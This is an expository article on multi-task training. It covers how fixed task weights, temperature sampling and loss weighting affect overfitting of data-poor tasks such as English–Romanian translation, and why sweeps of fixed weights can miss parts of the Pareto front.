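# Fixed task weights, Pareto trade-offs and the overfitting of data-poor tasks in multi-task training

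## Training one model on tasks of very different sizes

Multi-task training means training a single machine learning model on several tasks at once, each with its own kind of example and its own measure of error. In machine translation, a task is usually one direction, such as English to French. In a general language model, it may be one language or one domain of text, such as computer code. The tasks share the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, so what the model learns from one task can help or hurt its performance on the others.

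Engineers train one model on several tasks partly to have fewer models to maintain. In *Google's Multilingual Neural Machine Translation System*, Johnson, Schuster and colleagues (2016) noted that Google supported more than 100 languages, so one model per language pair would in theory require 100² models. Translating only into and out of English would still require over 200. They instead used a single network, with a marker at the start of each input sentence to specify the output language.

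The other attraction is transfer, where one task does better because of what the model learned from another. *Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation in the Wild* (Arivazhagan, Bapna and colleagues, 2019) trained one model to translate between English and 102 other languages, and compared it with separate models for each pair. It scored the output with BLEU, which measures the overlap between a machine translation and a human one (higher is better). For translation into English, the average score on the 25 languages with the least data rose from 21.63 with separate models to 26.96 with the shared model. On the 25 languages with the most data, it fell from 37.61 to 33.85. Researchers use the term "interference" for cases like this, where one task does worse because another competes for the same parameters or training steps.

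Transfer was much weaker for translation out of English. Even a model that Arivazhagan and colleagues trained only on translation from English scored 12.98 on the 25 smallest languages, compared with 11.72 for separate models. They attribute the weaker transfer to the output languages, because every example of translation into English trains the model to produce English, while each direction out of English has its own output language.

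### What happens in a training run

The loss measures how far the model's predictions are from the right answers, and training lowers it through small adjustments to the parameters, called training steps. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* defines a batch as the set of examples the model processes in one step. A pass over the data, or epoch, is complete when the model has processed every example once. In Google's example, a pass over 1,000 examples in batches of 50 takes 20 steps. When a run mixes several tasks, the model can make many more passes over one task's data than over another's.

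A model can reach a low loss on its training examples by memorising them, so developers also measure its loss on held-out examples, which are kept out of training. The model is overfitting when the held-out loss rises while the training loss keeps falling. *Lecture 5* (2020), a set of University of Toronto course notes, attributes overfitting to accidental regularities in the training set. If every handwritten 9 in a collection of digits happens to have a certain pixel switched on, the model may learn to recognise a 9 by that pixel instead of by its shape. Small datasets contain more of these accidental regularities and are easier to memorise.

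The usual defence against overfitting is early stopping, which means ending training when held-out loss is lowest, or keeping the copy of the model saved at that point. With one task this is simple, apart from measurement noise. With two tasks, each has its own lowest point, but only one model is saved. In *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) checked their two-task translation models every 5,000 steps and kept the step with the lowest average held-out loss. That average can keep falling well after the loss on one task has started to rise. In *Order Matters in the Presence of Dataset Imbalance for Multilingual Learning*, Choi, Xin and colleagues (2023) argue that early stopping is not a real remedy when tasks differ greatly in size, because the large task still needs much more training when the small one starts to overfit.

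Researchers first studied this problem in translation systems, but it also occurs in current language models. *mSFT* (Koh, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) describes it in fine-tuning, the later stage of training on collections of worked examples. Developers commonly give every sub-dataset in a collection the same compute budget. The model then overfits early on the tasks it learns quickly, while it remains under-trained on the slower ones.

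### How uneven the data are

Choi and colleagues took their translation data from WMT, a long-running series of machine translation competitions. Their English–French set has 40,853,298 sentence pairs, about 67 times as many as their English–Romanian set, which has 610,320. With batches of 1,024 pairs, a model trained on one set alone would take 596 steps to go through the Romanian data once and almost 40,000 to go through the French data.

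That imbalance is mild by the standards of the field. In mC4, a multilingual corpus of web text, Choi and colleagues count 13,396 billion characters of English and 0.8 billion of Gaelic, a ratio of 16,745 to 1. *UniMax* (Chung, Constant and colleagues, 2023) reports a ratio of more than 92,000 to 1 between English and Yoruba, the smallest language in its version of the corpus. Arivazhagan and colleagues gathered web data ranging from 35,000 sentence pairs for the smallest language to 2 billion for the largest. Researchers sometimes create an imbalance deliberately to keep their tests realistic, as in *TokEval* (2026), where the multilingual part of the training mix covers 30 languages and has 266 times as much Russian as Tamil.

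Researchers call the tasks with the most data high-resource and those with the least low-resource. Choi and colleagues note that the label depends on the model's capacity as well as the amount of data. It also depends on the length of training, since six hundred thousand sentence pairs would be ample for a run of a few hundred steps.

### Setting each task's share

Something has to decide how much each task counts. The standard method is scalarisation, which turns the separate losses into a single number by adding them up with fixed weights:

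L(θ) = w₁L₁(θ) + w₂L₂(θ) + … + w_K L_K(θ)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, Lᵢ is the loss on task i, and the task weights wᵢ are positive numbers that sum to 1. The developer picks the weights before training and keeps them fixed. In practice, most translation researchers draw each training example from task i with probability wᵢ, called the task's sampling rate, instead of multiplying the losses by weights. On average, this produces the same weighted sum. With a sampling rate of 0.3 for Romanian and 0.7 for French, a batch of 1,024 pairs contains about 307 Romanian pairs and 717 French ones throughout training.

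With two tasks a developer can simply try a range of rates. With a hundred that is hopeless, and the usual shortcut is temperature sampling, which derives all the rates from the dataset sizes and one adjustable number, the temperature τ:

qᵢ = Dᵢ^(1/τ) / (D₁^(1/τ) + D₂^(1/τ) + … + D_K^(1/τ))

Dᵢ is the size of task i's dataset and qᵢ is the task's sampling rate. At τ = 1 the exponent is 1, so each task's sampling rate is proportional to its dataset size. As τ grows, the exponent shrinks towards 0, so every term in the formula approaches 1 and the sampling rates move towards equality.

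For French and Romanian at τ = 1, the Romanian sampling rate is its size divided by the combined size, 610,320 / 41,463,618, or about 1.5%. At τ = 5, the formula takes the fifth root of each size, which gives 33.28 for French and 14.36 for Romanian. The Romanian rate is then 14.36 / 47.64, or about 30%. When τ is very large, each task gets about half.

| Temperature | Romanian rate | French rate | Romanian pairs in a batch of 1,024 |
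|---|---|---|---|
| τ = 1 | 1.5% | 98.5% | 15 |
| τ = 5 | 30.1% | 69.9% | 309 |
| τ very large | 50% | 50% | 512 |

At any temperature of 1 or more, the smaller task gets at most half of the samples, so anyone who wants to sample Romanian 70% of the time has to set that rate by hand.

The formula is the same across the literature, but the measure of size varies. Translation researchers count sentence pairs, Chung and colleagues count characters, and *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) counts words. (Arivazhagan and colleagues print the exponent as T instead of 1/τ, but they describe T = 100 as giving close to equal shares, which fits 1/τ.) The temperatures Chung and colleagues list for several well-known multilingual models range from 1.43 for mBERT to 3.33 for XLM-R and mT5. *Equity with Efficiency* (2026), a study of English and Southeast Asian languages,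 uses a lower value, τ = 1.21. Proportional sampling would have made its training text 94.3% English, and the researchers chose this temperature to reduce that to 89.7%, the English share in the data for Meta's Llama 2 model.

The choice has large effects. Arivazhagan and colleagues trained the same model at three temperatures, and these are their average BLEU scores for translation out of English:

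| Training | 25 largest languages | 25 smallest languages |
|---|---|---|
| Separate model per pair | 29.34 | 11.72 |
| One model, τ = 1 | 28.63 | 6.24 |
| One model, τ = 5 | 28.03 | 12.75 |
| One model, τ = 100 | 27.20 | 12.87 |

Increasing a small task's share of training helps it a lot at first and then very little. With proportional sampling (τ = 1), the small languages scored little more than half of what separate models achieved. Raising τ to 5 doubled their score and lowered the large languages' score by 0.6 points. Raising it to 100 lowered the large languages' score by another 0.8 points and barely improved the small languages' score.

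Temperature sampling also has only one setting, τ, for all the tasks. Chung and colleagues warn that there may be no value of τ that balances the large and medium languages as the developer wants without overfitting the smallest.

### Counting repetitions

A sampling rate is a share of the batch, and on its own it gives no hint of how often the model meets the same sentence. For that one needs the repetition count:

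r = (sampling rate × batch size × steps) / dataset size

The numerator is the number of examples that training draws from the task, and the denominator is the number of distinct examples in the task's dataset. A count of 1 corresponds to a single pass over the data, and a count of 50 means each example has been drawn 50 times on average.

At τ = 1, every task's dataset repeats the same number of times because its sampling rate is proportional to its size. At any higher temperature, smaller datasets repeat more often than larger ones. If one dataset is R times larger than another, temperature sampling draws from it only R^(1/τ) times as often, so the smaller dataset repeats R^(1−1/τ) times as much. For French and Romanian at τ = 5, that factor is about 29. For English and Gaelic in mC4, at the popular setting of τ = 3.33, it is about 900. Chung and colleagues calculate that at this temperature,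 a model trained on a trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models process) goes through the data for the smallest languages in mC4 more than 100 times.

### French and Romanian as a test case

With only two tasks, a single number sets both sampling rates, so a pair can be studied completely. Choi and colleagues trained a translation model on English–French and English–Romanian together, using three encoder layers for the English sentence, three decoder layers for the translation, and batches of 1,024 examples. They mainly studied a two-stage method, with 400,000 steps in the first stage and 50,000 in the second, but for comparison they also trained models at fixed sampling rates for the full 450,000 steps. For these models, they tried French rates from 10% to 90% in steps of ten points, with Romanian making up the rest. Xin and colleagues had earlier run the same sweep on datasets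 of the same size, also with batches of 1,024, but for 397,529 steps.

Such a run draws 460.8 million sentence pairs over 450,000 steps. Sampling in proportion to the data would give about 11 passes over each language. But the sweep starts at a Romanian rate of 10%, and each 10% of the batch amounts to about 75 passes over the Romanian data or little more than one over the French.

The results of a sweep like this can look like a trade-off between French and Romanian quality. An early experiment by Johnson and colleagues appeared to show such a trade-off. They trained one model to translate from English into German and French, with less data for German. When they mixed the data in its original proportions, the model scored 22.61 BLEU on German and 38.16 on French. When they oversampled German until the two datasets were the same size, German rose to 24.97 and French fell to 36.84.

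If that is a true exchange, the models are Pareto optimal, meaning that no other model would do at least as well on both languages and better on one. The Romanian results give a reason to doubt this. In *Upsample or Upweight?* (2024), which also pairs English–French with English–Romanian, the model overfitted Romanian at temperatures of 3 and 5, so Romanian was harmed by its own larger share of the training. When one task gets worse as another gets better, the two may be in conflict, or the training run may have damaged one of them in some other way, such as by showing the model the same few sentences too many times.

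## Weighting a task's loss and sampling it more often

Suppose a developer wants Romanian to count for 40% of training, although it makes up only about 1.5% of the sentence pairs. The developer can draw Romanian pairs 40% of the time, or draw pairs in proportion to the data and multiply the loss on each Romanian pair by a large number. Researchers commonly treat these two methods as interchangeable. *Upsample or Upweight?* cites Choi and colleagues, among others, as doing so and tests whether they are right.

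### Why the two look the same

Under sampling, training picks task i with probability wᵢ and then picks an example at random from that task's data. The average loss on such an example is Lᵢ, so the expected loss of one draw is

w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + … + w_K L_K

This is the weighted sum that defines scalarisation. Under loss weighting, training picks task i with probability pᵢ, its share of the combined data, and multiplies the loss by wᵢ/pᵢ. The expected loss is then

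p₁(w₁/p₁)L₁ + … + p_K(w_K/p_K)L_K = w₁L₁ + … + w_K L_K

The data shares cancel, leaving the same sum. The gradient, which measures how the loss changes with each parameter, is also the same on average, because the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients. In the running example, the multiplier is 0.4/0.0147, or about 27, for Romanian and 0.6/0.985, or about 0.61, for French.

The first of three theorems in *Upsample or Upweight?* establishes this equality for full gradient descent, where every step uses the whole dataset. Doubling the loss on an example there has exactly the same effect as adding a second copy of it, so runs using either method would follow the same path from the same starting parameters.

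### The same average with more noise

Stochastic gradient descent estimates the gradient at each step from a batch, not from all 41 million sentence pairs. A batch of 1,024 pairs drawn in proportion to the data contains about 15 Romanian pairs, each with its loss multiplied by 27. With a Romanian sampling rate of 40%, the batch contains about 410, each counted once. Fifteen pairs are too few to estimate Romanian's gradient well. Their number also varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 4, so Romanian's effective weight commonly ranges between 0.3 and 0.5 from one batch to the next.

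The second theorem states that the variance of the gradient under loss weighting is at least as large as under sampling. According to the third, the gap widens as the temperature rises above 1, provided the datasets differ in size. Both results come from the average squared gradient of a single draw. Write p(i;τ) for the sampling rate of task i at temperature τ, so that p(i;1) is its share of the data. Loss weighting draws task i with probability p(i;1) and multiplies its gradient by p(i;τ)/p(i;1), which multiplies the squared gradient by the square of that ratio. If the average squared gradient is the same for every task, loss weighting scales it by

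p(1;τ)²/p(1;1) + p(2;τ)²/p(2;1) + … + p(K;τ)²/p(K;1)

Sampling scales it by 1. For French and Romanian with a Romanian weight of 0.4, the expression is 0.16/0.0147 + 0.36/0.985, or about 11, nearly all of it from the Romanian term. The table gives the same calculation at other temperatures and the number of passes over the Romanian data in a run of 450,000 steps.

| Temperature | Romanian share of the objective | Multiplier on each Romanian loss | Variance expression | Romanian passes with sampling | Romanian passes with loss weighting |
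|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ = 1 | 1.5% | 1 | 1.0 | 11 | 11 |
| τ = 2 | 10.9% | 7 | 1.6 | 82 | 11 |
| τ = 3 | 19.8% | 13 | 3.3 | 149 | 11 |
| τ = 5 | 30.1% | 20 | 6.7 | 228 | 11 |
| τ ≈ 10.4 | 40% | 27 | 11.2 | 302 | 11 |

The figure of 11 is the ratio of the two methods' average squared gradients. Each variance is the average squared gradient minus the square of the average gradient. Both methods have the same average gradient, so the ratio of their variances is at least 11. The calculation assumes that both gradients are taken at the same parameters and that the draws are independent. A larger batch reduces both variances by the same factor, so their ratio does not change.

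The assumption of equal gradients is the most doubtful of these, since a model that has almost finished learning French may have much smaller gradients on French than on Romanian. *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients* (An, Ying and Zhu, 2020) gives a formula that keeps a separate gradient for each group. In the running example, loss weighting would have the lower variance only if the average squared gradient were about 45 times larger for French than for Romanian. The second theorem can therefore fail, but for this pair that would take an extreme difference in the opposite direction to the one described above.

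Sampling each task in proportion to its weight does not always give the least noisy gradient. In *Sampling and Loss Weights in Multi-Domain Training*, Salmani, Worah and colleagues (2025) show that the best number of examples per task in a batch is proportional to the task's weight times the typical size of the noise in its gradient. If French gradients were twice as noisy as Romanian ones, the best Romanian sampling rate for a weight of 0.4 would be 25%, with the Romanian loss multiplied by 1.6 to keep its effective weight at 0.4. Their experiments cover only regression and a small image classifier. Adjusting the sampling did not help on the classifier, which they attribute to the two groups having similar noise.

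More noise also limits the learning rate (which sets the size of each step) that training can safely use. An and colleagues study a toy problem with one parameter and two groups, where each group's loss has its own minimum. With sampling, the minimum of the group with the larger weight is stable up to a learning rate of 2. With loss weighting, the limit is 2 divided by the multiplier on that group's loss, so a multiplier of 27 would lower it to about 0.07. In one of their simulations, a loss-weighted run started close to the better of the two minima but jumped away within a few steps and settled in the worse one, while a run with sampling stayed near the better one.

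### Eleven passes or three hundred

The last two columns of the table show a difference in passes over the data that the expected loss does not reflect. When Romanian is sampled 40% of the time, 184 million of the run's 460.8 million pairs are Romanian, so the run makes about 302 passes over the Romanian data and fewer than 7 over the French. With loss weighting, it makes 11 passes over each, as in proportional sampling.

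A low repetition count is weak evidence that a small dataset is safe from overfitting when its loss has a large weight. Each of the 11 passes in the loss-weighted run counts 27 times as much, so together they add up to about the same total as 302 passes at a weight of 1. By the first theorem, the two runs would fit the Romanian training sentences equally closely if noise played no part.

Loss weighting also divides computation among tasks without regard to their weights, because each example takes about the same computation to process whatever its weight. *AutoMixAlign* (2025) makes this point in explaining why it offers a sampling version of its method. In the running example, French takes up 1,009 of the 1,024 places in a batch but accounts for only 60% of the objective.

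### The translation experiments

*Upsample or Upweight?* tests the theorems by training translation models from English into Romanian and one high-resource language (French, Czech or Chinese). The high-resource sets have 40 to 56 million pairs. The paper compares each run sampled at a temperature of 2, 3 or 5 with one that draws pairs in proportion to the data and uses the matching loss weights.

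On the Czech–Romanian pair, the variance of the gradient's length between batches was 2.25 with loss weighting and 0.62 with sampling. This supports the second theorem's prediction that loss weighting gives the higher variance. The experiment does not test the predicted size of the difference, because it measured only the gradient's length and the theorem also covers its direction.

Sampling reached a low held-out loss in fewer steps than weighting at every temperature, and its lead grew with the temperature, as the third theorem would suggest. But with sampling at τ = 3 and τ = 5, the model began to overfit Romanian while it was still improving on French. This led the researchers to propose Cooldown, a schedule that lowers the temperature partway through training. They also report that sampling and weighting converge to the same held-out loss, given enough steps.

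Those last two findings are hard to reconcile. If the loss-weighted run had avoided overfitting, its final Romanian loss should have been lower than the sampled run's, rather than matching it.

Timing may explain it. Both methods lower the same weighted training loss, but sampling lowers it faster, so it would also start overfitting sooner. Loss weighting would then only delay overfitting, and the losses would meet once the slower run caught up. Alternatively, the final losses may match only where neither run overfits, for instance at τ = 2 or on the high-resource language. Comparing each run's lowest held-out loss on Romanian, at whatever step it occurs, would help decide between these explanations. If timing is the whole explanation, those minima should be about equal. The researchers explain the matching losses by the first theorem, but that theorem is about the training objective and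 guarantees nothing about held-out sentences.

### What changes with Adam

The theorems describe plain stochastic gradient descent, but the translation experiments used Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each parameter. Adam keeps running averages of a parameter's gradient and of its square, then divides the first by the square root of the second. If a developer multiplies every loss by the same constant, the constant cancels in this division. *Soft-Min-SNR as a Smoothed KL* (2026), a study of loss weights in diffusion models, notes that unequal weights still have an effect under Adam, but no longer simply scale the learning rate.

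Loss weighting has no effect, however, when each task has its own Adam optimiser, because each task's weight cancels in its own optimiser's division. *Adaptive Scheduling for Multi-Task Learning* (2019) noted this, and *Examining Common Paradigms in Multi-Task Learning* (2023) confirmed it on a toy problem. With one optimiser for all tasks, the weights still change the balance between them.

Adam probably makes noisy gradients slow training more. Noisy gradients have a larger average square, and Adam divides by the square root of that average, so the useful part of each step shrinks. Where noise dominates the gradient, an 11-fold increase in the average square would make that part about 3.3 times smaller. This would slow training with loss weighting, as the translation experiments found. A higher learning rate might recover some of the speed, but the experiments used the same rate, 0.0005,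 for both methods, so they don't show how much of the gap is due to tuning.

### A larger test in 2026

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Data Schedule*, trained language models of about 1.5 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens of general web text and mathematics. They wanted to know whether loss weights could improve a model without changing its data mix, but their results also allow a direct comparison of the two methods. A mix of 7 parts general text to 1 part mathematics, with a weight of 7 on the mathematics loss, has the same expected objective as an even mix without weights. So does a 3:1 mix with a weight of 3. These are the scores with Muon, a newer optimiser, on MMLU (multiple-choice questions across many subjects) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems):

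| General text : mathematics | Weight on mathematics loss | Mathematics tokens seen | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 1 | 15 billion | 31.67 | 59.89 |
| 3:1 | 3 | 7.5 billion | 31.75 | 56.71 |
| 7:1 | 7 | 3.75 billion | 31.19 | 48.98 |

The mathematics score fell as the multiplier grew. With AdamW, a common variant of Adam, the even mix scored 54.66 on GSM8K and the 7:1 mix with a weight of 7 scored 41.39. So with an adaptive optimiser, weighting a task's loss and sampling it more often can produce very different final results, even when their objectives match.

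Noise is only one possible cause. The models that sampled more mathematics also saw up to four times as much of it, and the collection held 17.2 billion tokens, enough to supply all 15 billion without repeats. For Romanian, sampling more often would only repeat sentences the model had already seen. Li and colleagues also applied the loss weights only after the first 20,000 of about 57,000 steps, so mathematics stayed at its lower, unweighted share for about a third of each weighted run. Each score comes from a single run.

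Li and colleagues view loss weights more favourably, and argue that developers should set the amount of data and the strength of its loss separately. With the mix fixed at 7:1, doubling the weight on mathematics raised GSM8K from 27.67 to 38.59 and MMLU from 31.40 to 32.27 under Muon, and both scores also rose under AdamW. The gain shows that mathematics needed more than its one-eighth share of the objective, but it is weaker evidence that loss weighting is the best way to increase that share. A plain 3:1 mix, which gives mathematics a similar share, scored 43.67 on GSM8K and 32.16 on MMLU. That is 5 points higher on mathematics and a tenth of a point lower on general knowledge, where a tenth of a point is about 15 of the 14,042 questions.

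## The Pareto front and what fixed weights can reach

Each choice of fixed weights, applied through either sampling or the loss, gives one model, so a sweep over the weights gives a series of models. In theory these are the best available compromises between tasks, but that guarantee has conditions, and real training runs meet few of them.

### Dominance and the front

One model dominates another if its loss is no higher on any task and lower on at least one. Suppose models A, B and C have French and Romanian losses of (1.2, 1.8), (1.3, 1.6) and (1.3, 1.9). A dominates C because its loss is lower on both languages. A does not dominate B, which has a higher loss on French but a lower loss on Romanian.

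A model is Pareto optimal if no other model dominates it. The comparison includes every possible setting of the network's parameters, even those nobody has trained. The Pareto front is the set of loss combinations that Pareto optimal models achieve. If one model is best on every task, the front is a single point and there is no trade-off between tasks.

### Why minimising a weighted sum leads to the front

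Let θ* be a setting of the parameters that minimises w₁L₁ + … + w_K L_K, with every weight above zero, and suppose that some other setting θ′ dominated it. Then Lᵢ(θ′) ≤ Lᵢ(θ*) on every task, with a strict inequality on at least one. Multiply each inequality by its weight and add them up. Since all the weights are positive, the strict inequality survives the addition:

w₁L₁(θ′) + … + w_K L_K(θ′) < w₁L₁(θ*) + … + w_K L_K(θ*)

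This contradicts the fact that θ* has the lowest possible weighted sum, so θ* must be Pareto optimal. Xin and colleagues include this proof in their study of translation models. The proof holds for losses of any shape, but only if every weight is positive. If French has a weight of 1 and Romanian a weight of 0, any model with the lowest French loss minimises the sum, however badly it translates into Romanian.

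The converse holds when every loss is convex, meaning that a straight line between two points on its graph never dips below the graph. Every Pareto optimal model then minimises the weighted sum for some set of weights, none negative and at least one positive.

Plotting every achievable pair of losses, with task 1 on the horizontal axis and task 2 on the vertical, shows why convexity matters. All points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line of slope −w₁/w₂. Minimising the sum means sliding that line as far towards the origin as it can go while still touching the achievable region. With convex losses, the front bulges towards the origin, so each of its points is where the line stops for some slope. If the front has a dent, the line stops at points on either side and never reaches the bottom of the dent, whatever its slope.

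### A front that fixed weights trace completely

In a model with one parameter θ and two losses, L₁ = θ² and L₂ = (θ − 1)², task 1's loss is lowest at θ = 0 and task 2's at θ = 1. With a weight of w on task 1 and 1 − w on task 2, the slope of the weighted sum is 2wθ + 2(1 − w)(θ − 1), which is zero at θ = 1 − w. At that point, L₁ = (1 − w)² and L₂ = w².

| Weight on task 1 | θ | Loss on task 1 | Loss on task 2 |
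|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.5625 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.5625 | 0.0625 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Every θ from 0 to 1 is Pareto optimal, and sweeping w from 1 to 0 reaches all of these values. Values outside that range are worse. For example, θ = 1.2 gives losses of 1.44 and 0.04, while θ = 0.8 gives 0.64 and 0.04. The two ends of the front are reached only when one task has zero weight, so the converse has to allow zero weights.

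Losses that are not convex in the parameters can still have a front of this kind. Replacing θ with φ³ in both formulas makes the loss on task 2 non-convex in φ but leaves the achievable pairs of losses unchanged. *SURF* (Jiang, Huang and Chen, 2026) relies on a similar change of variables. If a one-to-one change of variables makes every loss strongly convex (curved upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount), sweeping the weights reaches the whole front.

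Even when fixed weights can reach the whole front, a handful of them may cover it poorly. Jiang and colleagues show that evenly spaced weights generally give unevenly spaced points. Suppose the loss on task 1 is 10θ² instead of θ². The best θ is then (1 − w)/(1 + 9w), and the nine weights from 0.1 to 0.9 all give values between 0.01 and 0.47. The loss on task 1 stays below 2.3 for these weights, although the front extends to a loss of 10. Xin and colleagues found a similar imbalance in a street-scene dataset, where the loss for labelling objects was about ten times the loss for estimating depth. Most of the best models had a weight below 0.2 on the labelling task.

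### A compromise that no weighting selects

Now suppose only three models are possible. The task 1 specialist has losses of (0, 1), the task 2 specialist has (1, 0), and a compromise model has (0.6, 0.6). The compromise is Pareto optimal because each specialist has a loss of 1 on one task. With weights of w on task 1 and 1 − w on task 2, the weighted sums are 1 − w for the task 1 specialist, w for the task 2 specialist, and 0.6 for the compromise. Either w or 1 − w is always 0.5 or less, so a specialist always has the lowest weighted sum.

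In a sweep, the losses would jump from (1, 0) to (0, 1) as w passed 0.5. If the compromise had losses of (0.4, 0.4), it would have the lowest weighted loss for every w between 0.4 and 0.6. *Pareto Multi-Task Learning* (2019) argues against relying on sweeps of fixed weights, partly because they miss solutions on the dented parts of a front.

Tchebycheff scalarisation avoids the problem by minimising the largest weighted loss instead of the sum:

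max(w₁L₁, w₂L₂, …, w_K L_K)

With weights of 0.5, both specialists score 0.5 and the compromise scores 0.3, so the method selects the compromise, as it does for any w between 0.375 and 0.625. The method can select any Pareto optimal model whose losses are all above zero, if each weight is proportional to 1/Lᵢ for that model. All its weighted losses are then equal, so a model with a lower maximum would be better on every task, which Pareto optimality rules out.

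The maximum of the weighted losses is harder to minimise than their sum, because only the task with the largest weighted loss affects the gradient at any moment, and training can switch abruptly from one task to another. *Smooth Tchebycheff Scalarization for Multi-Objective Optimization* (2024) replaces the maximum with a smooth approximation, which makes training converge much faster. In *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a benchmark for reinforcement learning with several objectives, the smooth version was the most robust of the methods tried on fronts with deep dents.

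It also needs an estimate of the best value each task could reach on its own. Subtracting a constant from one task's loss does not change which model minimises a weighted sum, but it can change which one minimises the maximum. If one of two languages is inherently harder to predict, its loss may stay larger with any model, and minimising the maximum of the raw losses would then neglect the other language. *On the sample complexity of semi-supervised multi-objective learning*, by Wegel, So and colleagues (2025), therefore takes the maximum over the tasks' excess losses, the amounts by which their losses exceed the lowest that any predictor could achieve on each task.

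### Networks too narrow for all their tasks

The three-model example is artificial, so it doesn't show whether neural networks can have dented fronts. In *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*, Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023) prove that even very simple ones can. They study two-layer linear networks. A shared layer compresses the input to q numbers, where q is the network's width, and each of the k tasks predicts from a weighted combination of those numbers. All tasks receive the same inputs and use squared-error loss.

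If q is at least k, the network can give every task its best linear prediction at once, so the front is a single point and any positive weights reach it. If q is smaller, the tasks compete for the available width. Hu and colleagues analyse the two extremes, q = 1 and q = k − 1.

A small example shows how fixed weights fail. The input consists of three unrelated signals of equal strength, a, b and c. Task 1 is to predict a + b, task 2 a + c, and task 3 b + c, with each target scaled so that ignoring the input gives a loss of 1. A network of width 2 can keep only two combinations of the three signals, so it must discard a third, and its loss on each task depends on which combination it discards.

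| Combination lost | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a − b | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| a − c | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| b − c | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 3c − a − b | 0.182 | 0.182 | 0.182 |

The balanced network in the last row is Pareto optimal, but it doesn't minimize the weighted sum for any choice of weights. At least one task must have a weight of a third or more, and the network with zero loss on that task has a weighted sum of at most 0.25 × 2/3, or 0.167, which is below the balanced network's 0.182.

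Hu and colleagues call the geometry behind this a multi-surface structure. At width k − 1, the loss on a task is the square of the overlap between its target and the lost combination. The overlap can be positive or negative, and each pattern of signs across the tasks gives a separate smooth surface of achievable losses. Reversing all the signs gives the same surface, so k tasks give 2^(k−1) surfaces, or four in this case.

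The balanced point lies where three of these surfaces meet, because dropping 3a − b − c, 3b − a − c or 3c − a − b gives exactly the same losses. On a smooth surface, a point can minimise the weighted sum of losses only if the weight vector is perpendicular to the surface there. For 3c − a − b, that means a weight of 5/11 on task 1 and 3/11 on each of the others. For 3b − a − c, the weight of 5/11 must be on task 2. No single set of weights can satisfy both conditions, a conflict that Hu and colleagues call gradient disagreement.

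They also work out when fixed weights can reach the whole front. At width 1, they can if the signs of some targets can be reversed so that no two targets are negatively correlated. Under mild technical assumptions, this condition is also necessary. At width k − 1, the same test applies to the inverse of the correlation matrix. The example above passes at width 1 because all three correlations are positive, but it fails at width 2. The width 1 test quickly becomes harder to pass as the number of tasks grows. With three tasks, four of the eight possible patterns of positive and negative correlations pass, while with ten tasks, 512 of about 35 trillion do.

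### The robot experiment

Hu and colleagues tested the theory on SARCOS, a robotics dataset in which the model predicts torques from positions, velocities and accelerations. They chose three of the seven torques, a set that fails the test for width 1, and used a network of that width on 40,000 training examples. They drew 100,000 random weightings and calculated the best network for each weighting directly, so poor training could not affect the result. The solutions left a large area in the middle of the front empty. They clustered near its corners and along parts of its edges, where the network does well on one or two torques and poorly on the rest.

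Hu and colleagues then ran two multi-task optimisers, MGDA and a faster variant called MGDA-UB, which adjust the balance between tasks during training. Both ended in the empty middle. They ran each optimiser another 300 times from random starting points and dropped the runs with an error above 1 on any task. The remaining 198 MGDA runs and 240 MGDA-UB runs also ended in the middle.

The evidence that fixed weights leave a gap is solid, but the evidence that the optimisers' solutions are Pareto optimal is weaker. On standardised data like that of Hu and colleagues, always predicting the average gives an error of 1, and about a third of the MGDA runs did worse than that on at least one task. They rely on training to convergence to guarantee Pareto optimality, but convergence shows only that no small change would improve every task.

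Their three-task illustration shows the difference. With the target vectors they list, one network of width 1 captures about 4% of each target, and no small change improves all three. A second network captures 96%, 24% and 24%. This second network also dominates the balanced point that they mark as Pareto optimal, which captures about 22% of each target. The theorems do not depend on this illustration, and the width-2 example above does have a balanced optimum that fixed weights miss.

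Hu and colleagues also propose training two networks with different fixed weights and choosing between them at random for each input. The expected losses are an average of the two networks' losses, which fills in any dent in the Pareto front. In the three-model example, tossing a coin between the specialists gives expected losses of (0.5, 0.5), both lower than the compromise model's. In the robot experiment, randomised pairs of networks filled the gap and dominated the solutions from both optimisers.

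This remedy has little use in translation. Each request specifies the target language, so anyone willing to store two models could send it to the better one. Doing so with the two specialists would give losses of (0, 0), but it would give up the saving that led engineers to train one model.

The theory has other limits. Hu and colleagues do not analyse widths between 1 and k − 1, and their tasks all use the same inputs, whereas each translation direction has its own sentences. They also show that a wide enough nonlinear network can fit every training example of every task, so its front is again a single point. Translation models lie somewhere between these extremes, and the theory doesn't establish whether their fronts have dents. Hu and colleagues say they do not dispute the experiments in which fixed weights did well, and they call for a theory that would explain them.

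### From the theorem to a training run

The proof that a weighted minimum is Pareto optimal assumes that θ* is a global minimum. Training a neural network may not find one, because gradient descent moves downhill from wherever it starts. It may settle at a point that other models dominate, or at an undominated point that is not the global minimum for any fixed weights. If the compromise model at (0.6, 0.6) were a local minimum of the weighted loss, a run that started nearby would end there, even though a specialist has a lower weighted sum.

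Training also usually stops before it reaches any minimum. With a limited number of steps, the sampling rate sets both the balance between tasks in the objective and the number of examples of each task the model trains on. A task with 10% of each batch may have a high loss because the other task outweighs it in the objective, or because it has not had enough training yet. A longer run would reduce only the second problem.

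The learning rate matters for the same reason. Xin and colleagues tried six learning rates, from 0.05 to 5.0, for each sampling rate. The highest often made training fail. In their French–Chinese experiments, runs with poorly chosen learning rates formed trade-off curves that looked like Pareto fronts, but better-tuned runs of the same network did better on both languages.

### Training losses and held-out losses

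Even a perfect minimiser would be optimal only for the training losses, not for the losses on new sentences. Wegel and colleagues distinguish a task's population loss, the average over all the examples the task could present, from its empirical loss, the average over its nᵢ training examples. Each kind of loss has its own Pareto front. Training with fixed weights optimises for the empirical front, while held-out loss estimates the population loss.

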